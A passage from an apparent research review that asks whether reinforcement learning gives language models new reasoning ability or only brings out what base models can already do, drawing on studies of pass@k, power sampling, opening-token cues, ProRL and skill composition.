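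A direct test would stop o3 from running code and measure how far its score fell. The closest published figures come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models trained by methods similar to o3's. At the highest reasoning level, access to a terminal for running code raised the larger model's Codeforces rating from 2463 to 2622 and the smaller model's from 2230 to 2516. At the lowest level, the smaller model did worse with the terminal. Running code helps when these models reason for long enough, but most of their rating does not depend on it. The figures cover every use of the terminal, not just brute-force checks.

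Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, attribute more of the performance to tools. They rated o4-mini-high, another OpenAI reasoning model, at 2,116 without tools, while reported ratings with tools exceed 2,700. But the two ratings come from different tests, and they also found that allowing several attempts raises results substantially. The gpt-oss comparison is better controlled because each model took the same test with and without a terminal.

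Even if all four premises held, the procedure might still have improved o3's score. Nobody has reported o3's results with the o1-ioi procedure added. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test, which used a different model, gpt-oss-120b, on the 2025 olympiad. The model scored 300 with random submissions and 447 with a procedure similar to o1-ioi's. Submitting the answers with the longest reasoning, much as OpenAI had done for o3, scored only 277.

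OpenAI later simplified its own contest systems and had trained models do more of the work of selecting submissions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that OpenAI's 2025 entry used general-purpose models, with another model and a basic heuristic to select the submissions. According to an OpenAI researcher whom Willison quotes, an experimental reasoning model chose which answers to submit at a university programming contest soon afterwards, without a special harness.

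OpenAI's comparison shows that better selection alone can't explain o3's lead. o1-ioi scored 362.14 when it could submit 10,000 solutions per problem, so even a perfect choice of 50 of those would have scored no higher. o3 scored 395.64 with 50 submissions, so its solutions were better. The brute-force example also shows that a trained model can, on its own, use a checking strategy that programmers would otherwise have to script.

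It is harder to tell whether o3 had a new ability. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi had already reached gold level. The main change was that o3 needed only 50, so much of the improvement could have come from making rare successes common. Its score was also 33 points higher, but that lead comes from a single contest with six problems, too few to show that o3 could solve problems that o1-ioi could not.

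## The argument that training only brings out what the base model can do

OpenAI's comparison left open whether o3 could solve new kinds of problems or had only become more reliable on problems that earlier models solved occasionally. Researchers call the first possibility acquisition, because the model gains an ability it did not have, and the second elicitation, because the model is made to use an ability it already has.

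Whether training adds an ability or only brings it out depends on what counts as already having it. On a workable definition, a base model can already solve a problem if it reaches a sound solution within a realistic number of attempts, or after a nudge that contains no part of the solution. Recent studies have allowed base models between 64 and 1,024 attempts. Requiring success on the first attempt would make every rise in pass@1 count as a new ability. If any conceivable success counted, no ability would be new, because a model that samples freely gives almost any text some tiny probability and would eventually write every proof.

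The argument that reinforcement learning only elicits runs as follows:

1. Given enough attempts, base models solve the same problems as their trained versions.
2. Small interventions that involve no training recover most of the gain.
3. Training therefore selects among abilities that the base model already has, and does not create new ones.

### Base models with many attempts

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by RLVR, using the same prompts for both. The trained versions were ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up as k grew and usually overtook them. The scores of Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level problems that it had not trained on show how this developed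 during one run:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With more training, the model became more reliable but solved fewer of the problems within 256 attempts. But Yue and colleagues also tried six training algorithms, and on MATH-500 all six trained models scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than the base model at 256 attempts.

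On the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model reached the right answer on 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model did so on 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Random guessing would also hit about 19 of the 30 answers, so Yue and colleagues removed the 12 problems that looked easiest to guess and read the chains of thought for the hardest of the rest. The base model had reached the right answer on seven of these, and in five of the six clear cases at least one solution was sound, though these are few problems to judge from. Wen and colleagues, who had another model grade the reasoning, found the trained model ahead at every number of attempts tested.

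Programming gives firmer evidence, because a wrong program rarely passes all its tests by luck. The curves crossed there too, although the starting model had already learned to follow instructions. In a published list covering about 50 of the problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of those 20.

Yue and colleagues suggest that the limit comes from the huge number of possible texts. An attempt far from what the base model would normally write is almost always nonsense and earns no reward, so training reinforces what the model already tends to write. They also showed that the same test can detect newly acquired abilities. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by distillation, on chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, kept scoring well above its base model as k grew. Its training data contained solutions that the base model had not written.

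*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar crossing in Qwen3-4B's results on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. With one attempt, the trained version scored 19.8% and the base model 10.3%, but with 256 attempts they were almost level, at 61.4% and 61.6%.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding and right after reinforcement learning. They sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, and it solved every problem at least once. Even a single sample was right 23.5% of the time, and eight samples included a right answer 78% of the time. The result shows that training can make a model reliable on problems it already solves some of the time, but it is little evidence about problems at the edge of the model's ability.

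In another small Qwen model, Du and colleagues found that much of the early gain came from better formatting. A short training run raised the share of answers in the required format from 9.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy under strict marking rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Over 2,000 more training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the gain from longer training went beyond formatting.

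### Power sampling

The second premise requires ways to improve a base model without changing its parameters. Karan and Du (2025) reasoned in *Reasoning with Sampling* that if training only raises the probability of the base model's most likely solutions, a different sampling method should be able to do the same.

Karan and Du's method, power sampling, favours texts that are likely as a whole. It aims to choose each complete text with a probability proportional to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for that text and α is a number above 1. They used α = 4. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model has four possible answers. One starts with A and has a probability of 40%, and three start with B and have 20% each. With α = 2, power sampling chooses the A answer 57% of the time (0.16 out of 0.28). The corresponding temperature, 0.5,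 chooses it only 31% of the time (0.16 out of 0.52), because it sharpens the choice of first token, where B has 60% and A has 40%. Karan and Du argue that the difference matters for reasoning, where a token may look promising because it has many continuations, even though none of them is good.

No program can calculate p^α for every possible text, so theirs approximates the result in steps:

1. The base model writes a block of up to 192 tokens.
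2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program scores the old and new versions by p^α, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each one. It keeps the new version if that scores at least as well. Otherwise it keeps it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two scores.
4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block and the program returns to step 2. It stops when the answer is complete.

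This is a version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics. The program has no answer key and gives the model no advice.

On MATH-500, training with GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 78.5%. Power sampling achieved 87% of that gain, reaching 74.8%, and a low temperature alone achieved two-thirds of it, reaching 69.0%. A large part of what training added was therefore less random sampling. Power sampling also wrote about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, made power sampling up to 12.6 times faster by concentrating the rewrites where the model is uncertain, with similar or better accuracy on this model.

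The trained models in this comparison were fairly weak. The GRPO version's answers averaged 671 tokens, against 600 for the base model, so it had not learned to produce long chains of thought as a model like R1-Zero does. Another of the three trained models, based on Phi-3.5-mini, did worse on programming after training than before.

Power sampling did much less for Zhang and colleagues. On MATH-500, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from training for three pairs of base and trained models. On the AIME, it did not reliably beat greedy decoding. Qwen3-4B scored 9.6% with power sampling and 16.7% with greedy decoding on the 2024 papers, and 13.8% with power sampling and 13.3% with greedy decoding on the 2025 papers. The share of AIME answers that ended in repetition almost doubled, from 6.7% to 13.1%. The sampler may have needed more rewrites, however. Zhang and colleagues divided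 a limit of 8,192 tokens into 16 blocks of 512 tokens and kept to ten rewrites per block, although Karan and Du had warned that larger blocks need more.

### Two opening tokens

A much smaller intervention is to write the first two tokens of the model's answer and let it continue. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, searched for effective openings without using an answer key. Their program listed 20 openings that the base model was already likely to write, sampled 16 continuations of each on 30 practice problems, and chose the opening whose continuations agreed most often on the final answer.

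For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen cue was a full stop and a blank line (together one token), followed by the word "Okay". This cue raised the base model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. The cue contains no instruction or example, but ten random openings gave accuracies of only 27% to 47%. Answer length doesn't explain the gain, since some other openings produced answers twice as long as "Okay" did, with lower accuracy than using no cue.

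Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the same opening from 14% to 65% in a training run by Wang and colleagues. The trained and base models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens. After that, the two models mostly made similar predictions when given the same text to continue.

Wang and colleagues then showed that "Okay" gets its effect from the training data. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of mid-training data and repeated that stage of training. A model trained on the original data scored 2.4% on MATH-500 when its answer opened with "Chicken", typically because it began writing about something else, in one case an invented problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data scored 37.2% with the same opening, almost as high as with "Okay" (38.3%). They also edited the data so that "Okay," introduced questions instead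 of reasoning. The model trained on that version scored 0.2% with the "Okay" opening, because it wrote a new question after it.

Instructions can work in a similar way. After Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, the model's score with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, and its score with "Think step by step" was 15%. A model may therefore respond to a familiar reasoning prompt partly because of the text that appeared with those words in training, regardless of what the words mean.

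### Steering the base model with a trained one

Researchers have also tried using a trained model to guide its base model at selected points. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a base model could carry out the separate operations of reasoning if given a signal for when to use each one. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or going back. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that pushed the model towards that kind of step.

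Both models then read the same text. Wherever they predicted different next tokens, a program used the reasoning model's activations to determine the category and added the matching direction to the base model's activations. For the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gain on average, while steering only 5–12% of the tokens. For four distilled models, it recovered about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, whereas distillation gives it new ones. Their conclusion about distillation agrees with that of Yue and colleagues.

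The experiment is weaker evidence for the second premise than the 76% figure makes it seem. The reasoning model still determined when to steer the base model and in which direction, and Venhoff and colleagues had trained the steering directions to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens. In the two larger models, recovery also fell on harder problems, from around 90% on GSM8K to between 50% and 60% on MATH-500. The base models could evidently carry out many of the reasoning steps, but the experiment doesn't show that they could organise them.

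Zhang and colleagues used a simpler method that borrows tokens directly:

1. A program gives both models the text so far and finds each one's most likely next token.
2. If the two tokens are the same, the base model samples the next token as usual.
3. If they differ, the program adds the trained model's token instead.
4. Both models continue from the new text.

They compared this with other interventions on the 120 AIME problems:

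| How Qwen3-4B produced its answers | Pass@1 | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model with power sampling at selected positions | 9.8% | None |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own likeliest token wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token wherever the models differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
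| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

The borrowed tokens made up only about 4% of the text. All answers with borrowed tokens began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, so the third row shows the effect of that word alone. The fourth row shows that only a small part of the benefit came from sampling less randomly at difficult points, so the trained model's particular choices mattered.

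### Why the two October studies differ

The two studies appeared in the same month of 2026. In the main result of Wang and colleagues, an opening recovered the whole gain, and in that of Zhang and colleagues it recovered about a third. Their other results help explain the difference. The last row of this table comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest from Wang and colleagues:

| Base model and test | No cue | With cue | After reinforcement learning | Share of the gain recovered |
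|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 121% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 7.6% | 21.3% | 21.9% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2022–2025 | 10.0% | 13.2% | 19.3% | 35% |

The difficulty of the test problems explains part of the difference. For Olmo-3-7B, the cue matched reinforcement learning on MATH-500 but recovered only about half the gain on the AIME. Difficulty can't explain all of it, because for Qwen3-14B the cue did about as well as training even on the AIME. That model is larger, and it was trained on problems from MATH, which are mostly easier than the AIME. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on a different collection, which was apparently hard, since the model's accuracy on it levelled off at just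 over 50%. Training on harder problems may teach a model more of what an opening word can't supply.

Both studies also tested Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, which allows a closer comparison. With one of their prompts, Wang and colleagues measured 54.9% without a cue, 71.5% with one and 75.4% after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues measured 71.1% without a cue, about the same as Wang and colleagues measured with one, and 84.4% after reinforcement learning. Prompt layout is a likely reason for the difference in base scores, because a different layout lowered Wang and colleagues' base score from 54.9% to 43.6%. If the layout Zhang and colleagues used had already brought out much of what a cue can, they were measuring the ability that remained, which is harder to elicit.

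The studies also chose their openings differently. Wang and colleagues searched for the best opening for each model and prompt, while Zhang and colleagues used the trained model's usual first word. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 31,744 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues to 8,192. A cue that leads the model into long reasoning may have less effect under the shorter limit, though the trained model faced the same limit. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown.

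For now, the second premise holds best for problems at the level of MATH-500 and for fairly light training. On the AIME, Qwen3-4B recovered most of the gain only with the trained model's help throughout the answer.

### Reasoning in the base model's training data

In Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, which are machine-generated examples of step-by-step work, begin with "Okay". The cue therefore acts much like a label for the kind of text that comes next. Phrases that signal checking appeared in 97% of the answers that began with "Okay", but in only 5% of those that began with "To", an opening more typical of textbook mathematics.

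So the "base" model had already learned from text how to write a long chain of thought and check its work. Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" in OLMo-3 and found that it became common during mid-training, which also suggests this. When two tokens bring out this behaviour, they elicit an ability that an earlier stage of training helped build.

The amount of such training seems to matter. After 10 billion tokens of the edited mid-training data, the "Okay" cue brought accuracy on MATH-500 to about 38%. In the released model, which had 100 billion tokens of mid-training, accuracy with the cue reached 78%. Wang and colleagues found that "Okay" already improved accuracy before mid-training, so mid-training is not the only source of the cue's effect. They found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, and noted that other researchers had seen only limited gains from reinforcement learning on Llama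 models until the base model received more mathematical training.

Whether training elicits or adds an ability therefore depends on the stage of training. Reinforcement learning may mostly elicit what mid-training taught, but the model still acquired the ability through training. The results on distillation support this. Distillation also trains a model on another model's written-out reasoning, and both Yue and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues found that it gave models something their base versions lacked. At most, the argument shows that one stage of training adds little. It is harder to apply to o1, since OpenAI has not disclosed how much reasoning was in the base model's training data.

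### How much a few choices can carry

Borrowing 4% of the tokens adds up to many changes over a long answer. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The trained model supplied 9,099 tokens that changed the text, or about 240 per answer. Three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3% were openings or pause words such as "Wait". Each borrowed token also influenced what the base model wrote next. On average, answers with borrowed tokens were almost twice as long as the base model's.

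A small share of the tokens could include most of the difficult decisions. If a grandmaster took over for two moves in a fifty-move chess game, the weaker player might win, but that wouldn't show that this player could have found those moves. The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where the decisions are. A classifier using only the base model's probabilities ranked a position where the two models' predictions differed greatly above an ordinary one about 97% of the time. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the hard part is choosing the right token at such a position.

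In the experiment by Venhoff and colleagues, the choice of operation also mattered, not only the timing. When they steered towards a random category at the same positions, the share of the gain recovered by two of the models fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Their claim that reasoning models learn when to reason seems to conflict with this, but "when" in their title includes knowing which operation fits the situation.

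Better choices at single steps can also add up to a new ability. Suppose a solution requires 20 right decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts (0.5^20). If training raises the chance to 95% per decision, the model will solve it 36% of the time (0.95^20). Training has added no new kind of step, since the base model could already make each decision correctly. But the base model would not find the solution in any realistic number of attempts, so by the definition given earlier, the trained model has gained a new ability.

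It therefore does not follow that training creates nothing, because a model can acquire solutions by choosing better among steps it already has. Elicitation still describes the results of Yue and colleagues well, since their base models reached most of the solutions within the attempts allowed. Base models are less likely to do so on longer problems, and some researchers who trained models for longer have reported problems that only the trained model solved.

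### Whether elicited reasoning is a script

Even if reinforcement learning only elicited abilities the base model already had, trained reasoning would not be equivalent to a script, because an outside program directs a script's steps. The opening "Okay" contains no plan, so the base model determines the steps, their order and when to stop. The cue's success shows that the base model can organise its own chain of thought on many problems, so there is less need for an outside script to explain what reasoning models do.

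The other interventions use an outside program, but the program doesn't supply a plan in those cases either. In power sampling, it chooses between versions of the text using the base model's own probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues borrowed tokens, the plan could come from either the base model or the trained one, and the trained model had to run at every step.

The researchers came closer to testing a script when they tried to replace the trained model's later choices with fixed rules. One rule, which inserted "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section straight after a formula, lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. A similar rule for "Re", which can begin words such as "Recheck", lowered it to 4.3%, and both rules together lowered it to 2.3%. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, so the word itself was not harmful. But under another rule, which inserted "Wait"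 whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. The right moment for a check depends on what the model has just written, and these rules used little of that information.

Instructions written for the purpose did better, but only on the easier test. Wang and colleagues had another language model improve the opening of Olmo-3-7B's answers, using feedback on which answers were right, and it produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully." This opening raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 67%, but on the 2024 AIME the model scored 9.3% with it and 12.0% without it. Neither study tried a script of several prompts, such as least-to-most prompting or Tree of Thoughts, on the same base models. A good script might recover more of the gain than a fixed opening or a rule for inserting "Wait", but its author would be supplying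 some of the direction that the trained model provides for itself.

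## The argument that training adds new reasoning ability

By choosing better among familiar steps, a model could come to solve routinely a problem that its base version would solve about once in a million attempts. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning adds abilities like this in practice. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some trained models solve problems that their base models do not solve in any practical number of attempts.
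2. Some of these solutions need combinations of skills that were absent from earlier training.
3. Training can therefore create a reasoning ability, as well as make existing abilities more reliable.

The conclusion is only that training can add new reasoning ability, so a few clear cases would be enough to support it. It is compatible with the crossing pass@k curves and the successful token cues, which concern problems the base model could already solve.

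### Why one success in a million is not enough

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it needs ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p) attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. If p is one in a million, that is about 693,000 attempts. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model would write 6.9 billion tokens for a single problem, more than the early version of o3 used on all 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at its high-compute setting. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 0.1%.

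Someone would also have to recognise the right answer. If a checker wrongly accepted one wrong answer in 10,000, about 100 wrong answers would pass for every right one. If training raised the success rate to 10%, seven attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one right answer.

Reinforcement learning can't easily build on such rare successes either. With 16 attempts per group, only about one group in 62,500 would contain a right answer, and the model would learn nothing from the others. If the model can learn to solve such problems at all, it probably has to learn from easier ones first.

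### ProRL and the effect of more attempts

The best-known attempt to extend a model's abilities through long training is *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA in 2025. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, so it was not a base model in the usual sense. They then applied reinforcement learning for far longer than most earlier studies, on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. To keep the model from settling too early on a few kinds of answer, they skipped questions it got right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt, and periodically replaced the reference copy of the model, which limits how far training can move it.

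*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with ProRL, compared the starting model with the trained one using up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Each cell of the table gives the scores before and after ProRL.

| Task | 1 attempt | 1,024 attempts | Most attempts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice problems | 0% → 18% | 48% → 100% | 100% → 100% (8,192) |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% → 88% | 41% → 100% | 90% → 100% (4,096) |
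| Boxnet, a planning task | 2% → 10% | 25% → 37% | 35% → 49% (16,384) |
| Leg counting | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% | 40% → 30% (1,024) |

In graph colouring, the solver must colour a set of points so that no two linked points share a colour. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved all of these problems and the starting model solved 41%, so by the working definition of ability used here, training had added the ability to solve the other 59%. As critics of the argument would expect, more attempts closed much of the gap. The starting model reached 90% on graph colouring with 4,096 attempts, and it caught up completely on the dice problems. On Boxnet, a gap of 15 percentage points remained even with 16,384 attempts.

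If a model fails all 8,192 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as one in 2,700, using a 95% confidence bound. Experiments of this kind can show how many attempts were not enough, which is what matters to someone who has to pay for them, but they cannot show that a base model would never solve a problem.

Across all the benchmarks, a later ProRL model solved 48 problems that the starting model had never solved within the attempts allowed, but it failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of the starting model's extra successes may have been luck. On the 2024 AIME, with 8,192 attempts, the starting model reached 93.3% and the first ProRL model 83.3%, but a program guessing at random would reach more than 99.9%. Training had made the model's final answers less varied, which makes lucky guesses less frequent. Luck is a poorer explanation for code, which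 has to pass tests, and the first ProRL model failed on 37 coding problems that the starting model had solved, while solving 16 that the starting model had not.

### Whether longer training only sharpens

Critics of *ProRL* can reply that even very long training mostly concentrates the model on answers it already favours. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training has two stages, the first narrowing what a model can solve and the second widening it. Results from Wu, Xuan and colleagues give this proposal limited support. In one 300-step run on olympiad problems, the number of newly solved problems fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at the end, while the number the model could no longer solve rose from 22 to 61. That run may have been too short to reach the second stage, but the later ProRL model was trained for 3,000 steps and still lost more than three times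 as many problems as it gained.

The number of attempts per problem during training may matter more than the number of steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that the ProRL model stopped improving at mathematics after about 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem, and got worse with further training. The same model started improving again when the researchers raised the number of attempts to 512. If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one right answer, compared with 40% of groups of 512.

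*BroRL*'s analysis of a single update gives another reason for the plateau. An update can lower the probability of correct tokens that none of the attempts included, and this effect shrinks as the number of attempts grows. So at least part of the plateau came from the training recipe. However, *BroRL* also raised the model's context from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens, and higher benchmark scores do not show that the model solved problems its starting version could not.

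### Composing known skills

To test the claim about new combinations, researchers need to know what a model had learned beforehand. This is almost impossible to know with ordinary mathematics problems, so several groups have invented their own tasks.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that transform a string and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function puts marks around every character, and another removes any character that repeats the one before it. Removing repeats from "aab" and then adding marks gives «a»«b», while the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b». The model has to predict the result without running any code.

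Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained in two stages. It first learned the single functions from its own correct solutions, which it had written with the definitions provided. In the second stage, it was given only the functions' names and trained on combinations of functions from one half of the set. The test used combinations of functions from the other half, which the model had never been trained to combine.

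| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions for two functions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27% |

The second row shows rejection fine-tuning, in which the model writes many solutions and then learns to predict the text of the correct ones. This method used the same problems as the third row, so practice on combinations was not enough by itself. After reinforcement learning on pairs, accuracy on four nested functions also rose, from 1% to about 15%.

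With many attempts, the starting model caught up with the trained model on problems with one or two functions. On problems with five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues call this clear evidence of a new skill, but a growing lead can still disappear with more attempts. Suppose a base model solves a problem 0.01% of the time and a trained model 0.1% of the time. The gap is 0.09 points with one attempt and about 54 with 1,024, but with 100,000 both models almost always succeed. The argument only requires that the ability was out of practical reach before training, and the result shows this.

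The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On problems with three numbers, a model that had learned the basics of Countdown scored about 17%. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20%, and training on combinations of string functions raised it to 35%, although the model had no reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had not learned the basics failed completely.

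The model learned to compose functions it knew only by name. It probably already had the general idea of composition, since its original training almost certainly included code with nested functions. Before the second stage, more than half of its failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, that mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were in working out a single function.

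Problems with more functions are also longer, so the model may have learned to handle longer problems rather than to combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse the two. They use Countdown to separate them, sorting solutions by the shape of the expression. The transfer to Countdown in Yuan and colleagues' experiment is hard to explain by length alone, since the Countdown problems had only three numbers.

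Other experiments have failed to teach models to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy, and found that they usually could not combine the skills. This agrees with the first row of the table, where the training problems also did not reward combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues. It trained on combinations of calculations in a finite number system, but reinforcement learning brought no improvement unless the model had already seen two-part worked examples.

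The difficulty of the training problems may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on problems with two functions, which their starting model sometimes solved, whereas *Select and Improve* trained on chains of three to five parts. A model that never completes such a chain gets no reward to learn from.

### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested the effect of difficulty directly. They trained small models of 100 million parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. A program generated arithmetic problems from a diagram of which quantities depend on which, then wrote them as stories, for instance about animals in a zoo. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty.

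Pre-training used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Zhang, Neubig and Yue then applied reinforcement learning with 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step matched the diagram. This excludes correct answers reached by luck, which make pass@k hard to interpret on the AIME.

| Test problems | Base model with 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning |
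|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all | Higher pass@1, no gain in pass@128 from any training range |
| 11–14 operations | Solves some | Higher pass@128 after training on 11–14 |
| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | Higher pass@128 after training on 11–14 |

Training raised pass@128 by as much as 42 percentage points, but only when the base model had room to improve and the practice problems were just beyond what it had mastered. These conditions explain much of the conflict between studies. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and code of kinds common in the base models' training data and found little gain at high k, whereas Yuan and colleagues used invented functions and found a large gain.

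The model still needed some exposure to a second story setting in pre-training before reinforcement learning could transfer its skills there. Transfer failed when that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pre-training data. When it made up 1%, all of it simple two-operation problems, the trained model could solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations. With the same total compute, models that had mid-training before reinforcement learning scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than models that had reinforcement learning alone.

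These models are tiny and do only one kind of arithmetic, so the result may not carry over to a model like o3. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, took a step towards larger models. They first trained a model on an artificial system of rules for rewriting symbols, where they could check every step. With reinforcement learning, the model first applied single rules more reliably, then combined several of them into valid shortcuts that it reused. With rejection fine-tuning, it produced many invalid shortcuts and stopped improving early.

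They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model pre-trained on ordinary text, to simplify logical circuits. With 16 attempts, the trained model found short valid solutions that its starting version rarely found with 1,024. It also used its shortcuts in a type of problem that the training had never required. The effect is therefore not limited to models pre-trained on artificial data, though circuit simplification is still a narrow task with an automatic check.

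### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied the same idea to competition mathematics. They ran three rounds of training on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with three steps in each round:

1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, which shows how hard the problem is for that model.
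2. A stronger model writes worked reasoning for ten problems that the trained model solves only after many attempts and ten that it has just failed to solve. The model learns from these examples.
3. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows, on a range of problems chosen to include hard ones but still produce some right answers.

Training with the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The curriculum versions solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts. The number of unsolved cases fell by 188, to 350, so the curriculum versions must have failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

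However, the starting scores look too low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scored 20.3% on MATH-500 with a single attempt, whereas Nie and colleagues measured at least 54.8% for the same model under a limit of only 2,048 tokens. On the 2025 AIME, three of the five starting models scored 20% or less with 256 attempts, below the 23% expected from 256 random guesses. Many of their attempts probably ended without a readable answer, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish and format an answer.

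The counts also don't fit the percentages for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its scores imply about 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the count is 86. The other four models solved 173 of their 452 initially unsolved problems, still a large share.

A more basic limit is that the worked examples came from a teacher. Each model had only about 60, but no comparison separates their effect from the curriculum's. Distillation was already known to add solutions that a base model lacks. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found the same when they trained one Qwen model on a single dataset in two ways. Supervised training on solutions kept or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. The curriculum study supports the claim that training can add ability, but provides little evidence about whether reinforcement learning can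 do so alone.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

An ability learned in training may still be narrow. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models had not developed a general ability to solve problems. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, crossing a river and rearranging blocks.

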